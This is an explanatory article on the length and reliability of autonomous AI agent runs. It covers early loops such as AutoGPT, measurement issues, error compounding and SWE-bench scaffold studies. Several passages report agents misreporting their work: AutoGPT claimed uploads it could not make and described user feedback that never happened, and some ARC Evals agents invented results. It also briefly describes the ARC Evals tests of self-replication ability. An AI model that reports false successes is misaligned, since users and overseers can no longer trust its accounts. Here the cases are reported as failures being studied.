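# How long AI agents run on their own: from the 2023 agent loops to the multi-day runs of 2026

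## How an agent run works and how its length is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last. The tools may let it run commands, edit files, search the web or start other agents. An ordinary chatbot answers one message and waits for the next, while an agent can take hundreds of actions on a single request before it returns control to the user. A run is everything that an agent, or a team of agents, does toward one goal from the time a person starts it until its final stop. In spring 2023, programs such as AutoGPT put a language model in this kind of loop and usually stalled within minutes. By 2026, AI companies were describing runs that lasted for days. The early and recent runs are hard to compare because "how long it ran" can refer to at least six different quantities.

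### The loop, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the loop to developers with an example in which a programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test is a short program that checks whether another program behaves as intended.) The model receives the request and a list of the tools it may use. It can only produce text, so it cannot run the tests itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a certain command. The software around the model, known as the scaffold or "harness", runs the command and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the text that the model reads next. On the second pass, the model calls tools to read the program and its test file, and the scaffold supplies both. On the third, it calls tools to edit the program and rerun the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it writes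 a sentence reporting the fix and makes no tool call.

That fourth output ends the run because the scaffold loops only until the model produces an output with no tool call. The programmer can also cap the number of passes or the money spent; a cap of two passes would have stopped this run before the edit. The basic rule doesn't check whether the work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark that has coding agents extend a program in stages, agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

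A step is one pass of the loop, in which the model reads, acts and receives the result. The text the model reads grows with every step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent resends the whole history each time it calls the model, including the request and every tool call and result so far. Before the model reads this text, software splits it into tokens, which are often a short word or part of one. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including those it writes. Hundreds of tool calls can fill the window, and the scaffold then has to replace older history with a summary (compaction) for the run to continue.

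In an invented example, the history re-sent to the model at each step starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step. At step 100 the model reads 208,000 tokens, which brings the total it has read over the run to 10.9 million, though it may have written only 50,000. Doubling the number of steps would nearly quadruple the reading. OpenAI reduces the computation by reusing earlier results for the unchanged part of the text. A statement that an agent "used ten million tokens" doesn't distinguish tokens read from tokens written.

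### One run, several lengths

In another invented case, a developer asks an agent at 9:00 to move a web shop to a new database. The agent works for 20 minutes and then asks which of two designs the developer prefers. The developer is in meetings and doesn't answer until 12:20. The agent then starts eight subagents, which work in parallel for 50 minutes, each on its own part of the shop. It spends another 10 minutes combining their results and stops at 13:20.

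| Measure | Value for this run |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock time, from start to final stop | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Length of the first turn | 20 minutes |
| Length of the second turn | 1 hour |
| Working time summed over all agents | 7 hours 10 minutes |
| Steps taken by the main agent | 40 |
| Steps taken by all agents | 600 |
| Tokens written by all agents | 300,000 |
| Human task time: how long a skilled person would need | 40 hours |

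A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Someone could truthfully describe this run as 20 minutes of unbroken work, seven hours of agent work or a working week, though the longest of these is more than 100 times the shortest.

Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single step, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply. The repair of auth.ts therefore took four turns by Anthropic's definition and one by Bolin's. Anthropic's basic token count covers only the main agent, and a separate field covers the subagents.

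All these numbers can change without the agent becoming more capable. Wall-clock time includes waiting for people and for programs to run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 642 programming tasks under three scaffolds. For one model, GLM-5.3, testing, building and automatic code checks took 30% to 58% of the wall-clock time, depending on the scaffold. Another, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while solving nearly the same share of tasks. Faster hardware and parallel subagents also shorten a turn even when the work is the same.

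Length does not imply success either. In the same study, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved one. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents step by step and found that only 18% of failed runs ended quickly after the point from which they never recovered. Agents that kept trying to fix the wrong problem went on for a median of 21 more steps.

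Human task time measures how difficult a task is, but it is the measure people most often mistake for running time, probably because it is given in hours. The research organisation METR uses it to define a model's "time horizon", the human task time at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares time horizon with running time. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while in Anthropic's coding product only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Both figures can be true because a model can do in minutes what takes a person hours, and because in daily use people interrupt it and it stops to ask questions.

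A scheduled job can also inflate the figures. If a scheduler starts an agent at six every morning to sort the day's mail, each time with an empty history, the owner may say after three months that the agent has been running for three months, but it has made about ninety short runs. Tuesday's session does not build on Monday's, so a mistake on Monday cannot affect Tuesday's work, and the history never grows beyond one day's mail. But if a scaffold opens a fresh session to continue an unfinished proof from saved notes, that is still the same run, because today's work depends on yesterday's. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, similarly distinguishes a single attempt that outgrows the context window from information carried across separate sessions.

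### Why long runs fail: the arithmetic of compounding errors

Long tasks are hard because their steps depend on each other. Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier results. The probability of completing the task is then pⁿ. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time.

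The formula also gives the number of steps n that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Solving pⁿ = s gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% success rate, n is about 69 steps at p = 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic lesson from this. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

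Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute, its success rate has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This model fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which Ord took as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

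### How repair breaks the rule

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the pⁿ rule assumes that p stays constant and that the agent never corrects an error. Their experiment gave evidence against the first assumption. They had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and they planted wrong answers in the history. The more wrong answers the history held, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. For such a model, one mistake makes the next more likely, so success falls faster than pⁿ. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect.

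An agent is more likely to finish a task if it can repair its errors. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, and the agent undoes a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm, then a step leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of finishing is [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ. For 100 steps at p = 99%, that chance is 37% with no repair, 74% if the agent repairs seven errors in ten, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many errors, if one ignores the extra steps that repairs take.

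Seven in ten is close to the rate measured in *LH-Bench* (2026), where agents turning graphic designs into working code corrected 70.3% of 590 errors themselves. The rate depended heavily on the feedback. Agents recovered more than 85% of the time when a clear message identified the fault in the code, as a compiler's messages do, but only 17% of the time when they got ambiguous signals about configuration. In the formula above, a 100-step task would have an 86% chance of success at the first rate and a 43% chance at the second.

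But most of those 590 errors were failed tool calls, which produce a visible sign of trouble. Silent errors are harder to notice. In *FeatureArc*, agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so errors seem easier for agents to fix than to notice.

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which a silent error spread. At step 2 the agent tried to move into a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong place and saw the first error message at step 23. Across the failed runs in their study, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign at around step 16. Agents also made errors in successful runs, and recovered from at least one in 71% of them. Error signals appeared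 about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Part of that gap may arise because easier tasks have easier errors. The models dated from 2025, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current agents.

With enough checking, the pⁿ rule hardly matters. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing a million-step task without errors by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and correcting mistakes along the way. Without correction, an agent that failed an average of one step in a million would have had only a 37% chance of finishing. However, the steps in the experiment were defined in advance, and on most real tasks working out the steps is a good part of the work.

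In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis after a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as a run goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves of this kind cannot establish whether it does, because a mix of easier and harder tasks can produce the same pattern. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 100 minutes, overall success is about 25% on 100-minute tasks and 12.5% on 200-minute ones. That is twice what squaring predicts, although the risk within each task never changes, because almost all the successes at these lengths come from the tasks with the longer half-life. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations, and in METR's data Zhao found no evidence from them of a falling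 risk. For five leading models they pointed to a rising risk, under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. *The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding a "useful null model", which seems about right, since pⁿ is a baseline for judging agents but a poor forecast of what any particular agent will do.

### Model, scaffold or training

Runs can grow longer for three reasons. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes per step. A better scaffold may return clearer error messages or preserve the right notes when the context window fills. Developers may also have trained the model specifically for long work, for instance by reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic check, such as a test suite, where the model earns a reward when its work passes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an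 earlier GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action, but reading the transcripts cannot show which of the three reasons explains the change.

Dividing the credit for an improvement between the model and the scaffold is difficult, partly because of the arithmetic. Suppose an old model in an old scaffold finishes 20% of long tasks. Replacing only the model raises this to 30%, as does replacing only the scaffold, but replacing both raises it to 60%. Each change adds 10 points on its own, and the other 20 appear only when both are made. If the model is credited first, it gets 10 points and the scaffold gets 30, and the opposite order swaps those shares. A company that launches a new model inside a new version of its product publishes only the 20% and 60% figures. *MedicalHarness* (2026) shows the remedy, which is to run every model in every scaffold several times and report the interaction separately.

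Studies that hold one part fixed disagree about how much each part matters. Dan and colleagues found that the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run solved its task, and the scaffold 0.3%, against 32% for the task itself. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites cases in which a change of scaffold alone moved a model's score by 34 to 48 points. Some of the disagreement probably arises because the three models in the first study solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks under every scaffold, which left little variation to explain. Figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. Scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. These figures all measure success, but a scaffold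 can also greatly change the length of a run with little effect on its result, as Kimi K3's doubled token use shows.

Records of everyday use also reflect how users behave. Anthropic found that the longest turns in its coding product lengthened smoothly across model releases in late 2025. Better models alone should have produced jumps, so Anthropic suggested that users were coming to trust the agent with more. Training is the hardest of the three causes to isolate from outside, because companies seldom release the same model with and without one stage of its training, whereas anyone can run the same model in two scaffolds.

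## Records of the first agent loops in 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, who publishes as Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Three days later Yohei Nakajima released a similar program, BabyAGI. Both were free, and anyone with paid access to OpenAI's models could run them at home. By 21 April, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its project page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, warned that the program might do badly in complex business settings and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

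ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, used the same loop before either program existed, and had the model write out a thought before each action. Chen, writing for the venture capital firm Sequoia in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, read AutoGPT's code and found a modified ReAct loop. ReAct confined the model to a few predefined actions, whereas AutoGPT let it browse the open web, write files and run code it had written.

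### The prompt, the task list and the memory

A developer called stevenic spent a night feeding AutoGPT's prompt to GPT-4 by hand and published the prompt in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The prompt opens with the agent's name, role and goals, which the user supplies. It then sets the model's limits: a short-term memory of 4,000 words, no help from the user, and only the 20 commands listed. These commands include searching Google, browsing a website, writing to a file, running Python code, starting another agent, sending a tweet, doing nothing and declaring the task complete. The prompt also includes instructions to criticise its own behaviour constantly and to finish in as few steps as it can.

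The model has to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that a program can read. The first fields hold a thought, the reasoning for it, a plan, a criticism and a summary for the user, and the last holds one command.

In stevenic's test, the goal was to write a short story about flowers. GPT-4 planned to research flowers, think up several stories, pick one, write it, illustrate it and tweet it. Its first command was a Google search for the meanings of flowers. It then started a second agent to suggest stories, but did not pass on the search results. To choose among eight ideas, GPT-4 wrote a Python program to find the one with the highest rating, although it had typed the ratings into the program itself and could have read the answer from them. In a rewritten version, stevenic removed all calls between agents and roughly halved the number of calls to the model.

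The criticism field was AutoGPT's most distinctive feature. The model wrote the criticism in the same reply as the command and from the same information, so it could catch a bad idea but not a false belief about the world. Chen also describes a second call, in which the model judged the proposed action. This let the model reconsider the action but gave it no outside evidence.

For long-term memory, AutoGPT could use a vector database such as Pinecone. It turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and returns the stored texts closest to the current one. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, Xiao (2023) thought this was overkill because runs seldom produced 10,000 entries, and a computer could compare that many one by one in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. Xiao worked at Jina AI, which makes its own search software, but Chen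 also thought a plain file would do.

BabyAGI worked through a task list. IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* explains that the user entered an objective, a first task, and access keys for OpenAI and Pinecone. The program had the model carry out the first task on the list and stored the result. It then asked the model to suggest new tasks based on that result and to reorder the list, and started again with the task at the top.

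### How runs ended

Most accounts of these runs come from reviews, forum posts and bug reports. People had reason to post about loops that cost them money and about good demonstrations, so nobody can work out a failure rate from these records, but they do show how runs failed.

The best AutoGPT run recorded here, by a reviewer at Tom's Hardware, produced poor work. The reviewer asked for a three-page website for a made-up design firm, and AutoGPT wrote all three pages in about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. The home page described a team of experienced developers that did not exist, and the privacy policy listed personal data the firm would collect, although the reviewer had specified that it collected none. During the run, AutoGPT also reported "successes" in uploading the files to a server, although it had no login for any server and no apparent way to upload anything.

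In a second test, AutoGPT drafted a Windows tutorial and proposed testing it on a group of users. The reviewer approved the step to see how it would find them. About ten seconds later, AutoGPT reported that it had refined the tutorial based on user feedback, which it had invented. Chen saw a smaller invention when an agent planning a child's birthday party tried to open daughter_preferences.txt, a file that did not exist.

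Repetition was the most common complaint. Xiao cites tweets about AutoGPT looping for a whole night. Chatterjee reports the same thing in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, but shares several of Xiao's examples, so both may well rely on the same tweets. Chatterjee also quotes a Reddit user who said AutoGPT had completed none of the tasks they requested. In the bug report *google search failed repeatedly*, insightful_clock describes approving 20 steps in advance on a hosted copy of AutoGPT and returning to find that the search had failed 20 times in a row. The host blamed a fault in the connection to the browser, which explains why the search failed, but a person would have stopped trying much sooner.

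Malformed commands could stop a run before the agent took any action. If the model put a sentence in front of its JSON or left out a bracket, AutoGPT could not read the command. Users reported the bug in April 2023, and the developers added code that tried simple repairs and then sent the rest to a model to fix.

BabyAGI was more likely to lose track of its goal. When the Tom's Hardware reviewer asked for five Windows tutorials, BabyAGI listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, but then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It repeated this until the reviewer pressed Ctrl+C. *Hype grows over "autonomous" AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023), an Ars Technica article reposted by Creative Collaboration, reports that Nakajima could name only one project when asked for useful applications, and that project was still in development.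 In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the positive reports were mostly about things GPT-4 or Bing could do without the loop, and beyond those he noticed "a surprising amount of dead silence".

### Fifty steps in an 8,000-token window

The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which AutoGPT would exceed at step 11 by a rough calculation. The fixed prompt takes up about 1,000 tokens, and the replies in stevenic's test come to about 300 each. If each command returns another 400 tokens, about the length of a short summary of a web page, the history grows by 700 tokens per step. At step 10 the model reads 1,000 + 9 × 700 = 7,300 tokens and needs 300 for its reply, which just fits. At step 11 the total would be 8,300, so AutoGPT has to drop something. In the version that stevenic examined, a bug appeared to insert every reply into the prompt twice,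 in which case the window would overflow at step 8.

OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. If AutoGPT keeps only the latest nine steps in its context window, a 50-step run reads 333,500 tokens, writes 15,000, and costs about $10.90. Xiao assumed that every step filled the context window, with 6,400 tokens read and 1,600 written, which comes to $0.288 per step and $14.40 for 50 steps. Xiao gave 50 steps as a typical length for a small task but didn't explain where the number came from.

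At ten seconds per call, GPT-4 takes a little over eight minutes to run 50 steps. Chatterjee quotes someone on the forum Hacker News who complained that AutoGPT had "wasted $10 of API access". At Xiao's price, $10 bought about 35 steps, or six minutes.

The common claim that the first agents stalled within minutes rests on user reports and step counts like these. Nobody measured run length systematically in 2023. Clock time also depended on the user, because AutoGPT by default asked for permission before every step. The website took 45 minutes, and the overnight loops lasted for hours. "Minutes" is a fair guess at how long a typical run made progress, but the program could keep running as long as the user's credit lasted.

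### The first systematic tests

ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR, ran the test closest to what AutoGPT's users were attempting. The group tested whether agents could acquire resources and copy themselves to new computers, an ability it called autonomous replication and adaptation. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest task was finding a password on a computer, and one of the hardest was fine-tuning a language model to handle longer texts. Each agent tried each task once, for 48 runs in total. A person watched every run, overrode the models' refusals and could end a run if the agent kept repeating the same steps.

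The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed 3. All nine successes were on four easy tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up a number on Wikipedia. The researchers noted a loop or a repeated mistake in 11 of the 36 failures. Other agents invented a result, blamed an error on the wrong cause or gave up.

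In one run, a GPT-4 agent kept going long after an early mistake. The researchers had asked it to obtain a student's university login through a phishing email. The student had consented, and the overseers were ready to intercept any message. The agent handed the background research to a second agent without mentioning the university, and the second agent researched a different person with the student's name. The run continued for more than a hundred actions and ended with the agent repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a web host's sign-up page.

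Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight simulated environments, with tasks that took an estimated 5 to 50 steps. GPT-4 came first in six of the eight. It completed 78% of the household tasks, such as putting a pan on a table in a text-only house, but only 42% of the tasks on a real operating system and 32% of those on a database. Liu and colleagues also recorded how runs ended, with all the models pooled:

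| Environment | Ended normally | Hit the step limit or kept repeating | Reply in the wrong format | Action not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 23.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 8.0% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Knowledge graph (linked facts) | 30.1% | 67.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 10.2% |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
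| Household | 13.1% | 22.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 27.8% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

A run could end normally and still give a wrong answer. The pooled shares reflect the many small open models in the test more than GPT-4, which could not have scored 78% on household tasks if it had broken the rules as often as the average model. Some of the differences between rows come from the test itself. For example, the database environment checked the format strictly and allowed no second try.

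*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks in working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. A typical task was to find out when the user last bought shampoo. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds each. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41%. When given an instruction to stop if a task was impossible, GPT-4 ended many runs too early because it marked 54.9% of the possible tasks as impossible. Removing that instruction raised its score from 11.70% to 14.41%. GPT-3.5 more often invented answers, repeated invalid actions or ran out of steps.

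AutoGPT was tested on *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of 466 questions with short, checkable answers. The questions are simple but tedious for people, who answered 92% of them correctly and took from 6 minutes for the simplest to 17 for the most complex. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten, and Level 3 questions any number. *Eliza* (2025), which describes a later agent project, reports that AutoGPT answered 15.05% of the Level 1 questions, 0.63% of Level 2 and none of Level 3, while GPT-4 without the loop answered 9.68%, 1.89% and none. Overall, that is 5% with AutoGPT and 4% without. One of GAIA's authors worked at AutoGPT, so a careless set-up is unlikely to explain AutoGPT's low scores.

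AutoGPT's accuracy fell more from Level 1 to Level 2 than compounding errors alone would predict. If Level 2 questions were just twice as long, the pⁿ rule would give 0.15², or about 2.3%, but AutoGPT answered only about 0.6% correctly. Level 2 questions also require the agent to combine different tools, which may account for the rest of the drop. By October 2025, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions.

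### Planning, memory, tools and feedback

People in 2023 offered four main explanations for the stalling. Xiao blamed much of it on planning, arguing that GPT-4 was poor at breaking a problem into parts that AutoGPT's commands could handle. Chen thought the agents were strong at planning and weak at acting. One agent got the error "403: Unauthorized" when it tried to open a tweet, and did not work out that it might need to log in. The ARC Evals runs mostly support Chen. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but consistently failed when a difficulty came up. Some plans were bad from the start, though. One agent, asked to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image-recognition model. The records suggest that agents could write a plan but were bad at changing it.

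The short memory imposed by an 8,000-token context window can explain BabyAGI's forgotten tutorials and the details that agents failed to keep, but it does not explain the loops very well. One of the GPT-4 agents at ARC Evals had a window of 32,000 tokens, and six of its eight failures still involved a loop or a repeated error. When an agent repeats the command it has just run, the failure is still in its context, so a longer memory would not help. Runs in AgentBench almost never overflowed the context window, but this does not show whether short memory caused the loops, because the test software cut the history to 3,500 tokens before each call. Context windows are much larger now, which helps with forgetting more than with repetition.

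Bad tools clearly ended some runs, including the one with 20 failed searches. Better tools may also have helped on GAIA, where GPT-4 with ChatGPT's plugins scored 15%, three times AutoGPT's score, although the two set-ups differed in other ways. WebArena is the best evidence that tools were not the main problem. The students finished most of its tasks on the same websites, although they saw ordinary pages while the agents read a text version. At ARC Evals, an overseer fixed a fault in the browsing tool during one run, and the agent still failed.

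Sequoia Capital pointed to the lack of outside feedback, which could leave an agent stuck after it had imagined a step. This is the most convincing explanation for the invented results. AutoGPT's loop had no way to detect that the user testing had never happened, and the criticism field only prompted the model to give its opinion again. Kinniment and colleagues also saw agents recover from some mistakes, especially after an informative error message. But many of the looping agents reran a failing command even after getting an error message, so feedback alone was often not enough in 2023.

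The models' "temperature" setting may also have contributed to the loops. Kinniment and colleagues set it to zero, so the models always chose the most likely next token. A model that reads almost the same text twice will then tend to write almost the same command twice. The researchers warned that small changes to the temperature, the scaffold or fine-tuning might affect the loops, but they did not test this.

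A simpler explanation, compatible with all four, is that the models were not yet good enough at this kind of work. AgentBench used the same scaffold for each model, and GPT-4 scored 78% on the household tasks while GPT-3.5 scored 16%. In WebArena, with identical instructions, GPT-4 completed more than twice as many tasks as GPT-3.5. On GAIA, by contrast, running GPT-4 inside AutoGPT raised its score by one percentage point. Changing the model made far more difference in these tests than adding AutoGPT's loop, though a better scaffold might have helped more.

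It is harder to tell how much of the gap between models came from training. At ARC Evals, a pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task. The released version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further, completed four in nearly the same scaffold, but it also had a much longer context window, so the improvement can't all be attributed to fine-tuning. Chen suggested training models on records of agents at work, and Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) credits a related kind of training with making the later agents possible.

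## Experiments that changed the scaffold or the model

AutoGPT's users mostly ran one program with one model, so their reports rarely show whether the program or the model caused a failure. By 2024, researchers had a large set of realistic tasks with automatic checks and could compare agents more carefully. Some changed only the scaffold, and others changed only the model. Most of this work was on programming.

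### Tasks made from real bug reports

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from the GitHub records of 12 popular Python projects. Users of these projects report bugs or ask for features in posts called issues, and developers propose fixes in pull requests. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing.

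The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. To solve the task, it has to make the failing tests pass without breaking what already worked. The average issue is 195 words long. The average project has 438,000 lines of code and the developer's fix changes about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

The first models tested wrote a fix in one reply, using files chosen by a search program, instead of working in a loop. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. Even when the search program could supply up to 27,000 tokens of code, it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks, and the model had no way to look for others. Increasing the text to 50,000 tokens lowered Claude 2's score to 1.22%. Even with exactly the files that the developer had changed, it solved only 4.8%.

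Many later results use a smaller set of tasks, and scores on different sets are not comparable. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained tasks, mainly bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

### A better interface for GPT-4

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 Turbo in a loop and designed the commands to suit it. They argued that an ordinary command line suits agents badly because it has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file and often doesn't show whether an edit was valid.

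SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, and the model can scroll or jump to a line. The edit command replaces a range of lines and immediately shows the result. Before accepting an edit, the scaffold runs a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes such as wrong indentation. If the edit adds a serious error, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error with a prompt to try again. The search commands return at most 50 results, and if there are more, they display a message to narrow the search. The scaffold shortens every command output except the last five to one line. If a command prints nothing, the scaffold displays a message that it ran successfully.

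On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of the tasks without a loop, 11.0% in a loop with a plain command line, and 18.0% in SWE-agent. The loop added about eight points and the interface another seven. Both agents had a worked example to follow. Without it, the command-line agent solved 7.3% and SWE-agent 16.3%.

Yang and colleagues then changed SWE-agent one part at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
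|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |

Surprisingly, the agent did worse with a search tool that showed one result at a time, as many programs for people do, than with no search tool at all. It tended to step through every result, using up its budget and its context window. The smaller differences in the table may be chance. For instance, the agent solved only five fewer of the 300 tasks without the worked example. It solved 23 fewer without the edit command, a difference less likely to be chance.

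Longer runs mostly failed. Solved tasks took a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21, while unsolved ones took an average of 21 steps and cost $2.52. (Comparing a median with an average probably exaggerates the gap.) The scaffold stopped any run that reached $4, but 93% of the solved runs had finished before that, compared with 69% of all runs. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a bigger budget would help much. In 2024, these agents were limited more by their ability to use extra steps than by a shortage of them.

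Failed edits were one way that runs went wrong. About half of all runs included at least one edit that the linter rejected. Agents that attempted an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. The failure itself may have confused the model, or difficult edits may have been more likely to fail repeatedly.

### Devin, and a procedure with no agent

In March 2024, two months before the SWE-agent paper, the start-up Cognition launched Devin, which it called an AI software developer. In its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Cognition reported that Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks (13.86%) without human help. Cognition stopped each run after 45 minutes because Devin could otherwise run indefinitely. Of the successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes, which Cognition took as a sign that repeated attempts helped. One of its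 examples is better evidence of this. Devin copied a faulty line from the issue, got errors when it ran the tests, and corrected the line.

Devin's 13.86% looked like a large improvement on the best earlier result, Claude 2's, but SWE-agent soon solved 12.47% of the full benchmark. Devin was tested on only 570 tasks, so its score has a margin of error of about three points either way. Cognition also disclosed little about Devin's design or the models inside it, as The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* pointed out, so nobody outside the company could work out how much of the score came from the scaffold.

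Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether programming tasks needed an agent at all. They thought that current models chose their next action badly and that one wrong step could spoil all the later ones. Their program, Agentless, makes those choices in advance and uses the model only to fill in each stage:

1. The model reads a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones, and a search program adds more.
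2. It reads an outline of those files, picks out functions and then narrows these down to the lines to edit.
3. It writes 40 possible fixes.
4. It writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the program keeps a test that does.
5. The program runs the tests on all the fixes and submits the most common fix among those that do best.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved 18.3% at $2.53 per task. The best commercial system solved 43%, but its makers had not published how it worked. The comparison between Agentless and SWE-agent does not isolate the effect of the loop, because Agentless chose from 40 candidate fixes for each task while SWE-agent submitted one without such a selection step. The tests Agentless wrote to help it choose were also unreliable. It produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213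 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed once the developer's correct fix was in place.

Still, Agentless, which never let the model decide what to do next, beat every open-source agent of the time. Giving GPT-4o that choice cost more and produced results that were no better. But Agentless is limited for longer work because it goes through its stages once and stops, so it can't use extra time if a task turns out to be harder than expected.

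### The same loop with newer models

The case for the free-running loop grew stronger as models improved. In late 2024, Anthropic tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a short prompt and two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit files. The loop continued until the model ended it or the 200,000-token context window was full. The model solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, four percentage points above the previous record.

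Anthropic's example run took 12 steps, the same as SWE-agent's median for solved tasks. But many of Anthropic's successful runs took hundreds of steps, which suggests that this model could use extra steps to solve a task much more often than GPT-4 Turbo could. Anthropic's staff also noticed that the model corrected itself more often than older models did, and tried different solutions where those models had repeated a mistake. This was their impression from reading the runs, and they published no count.

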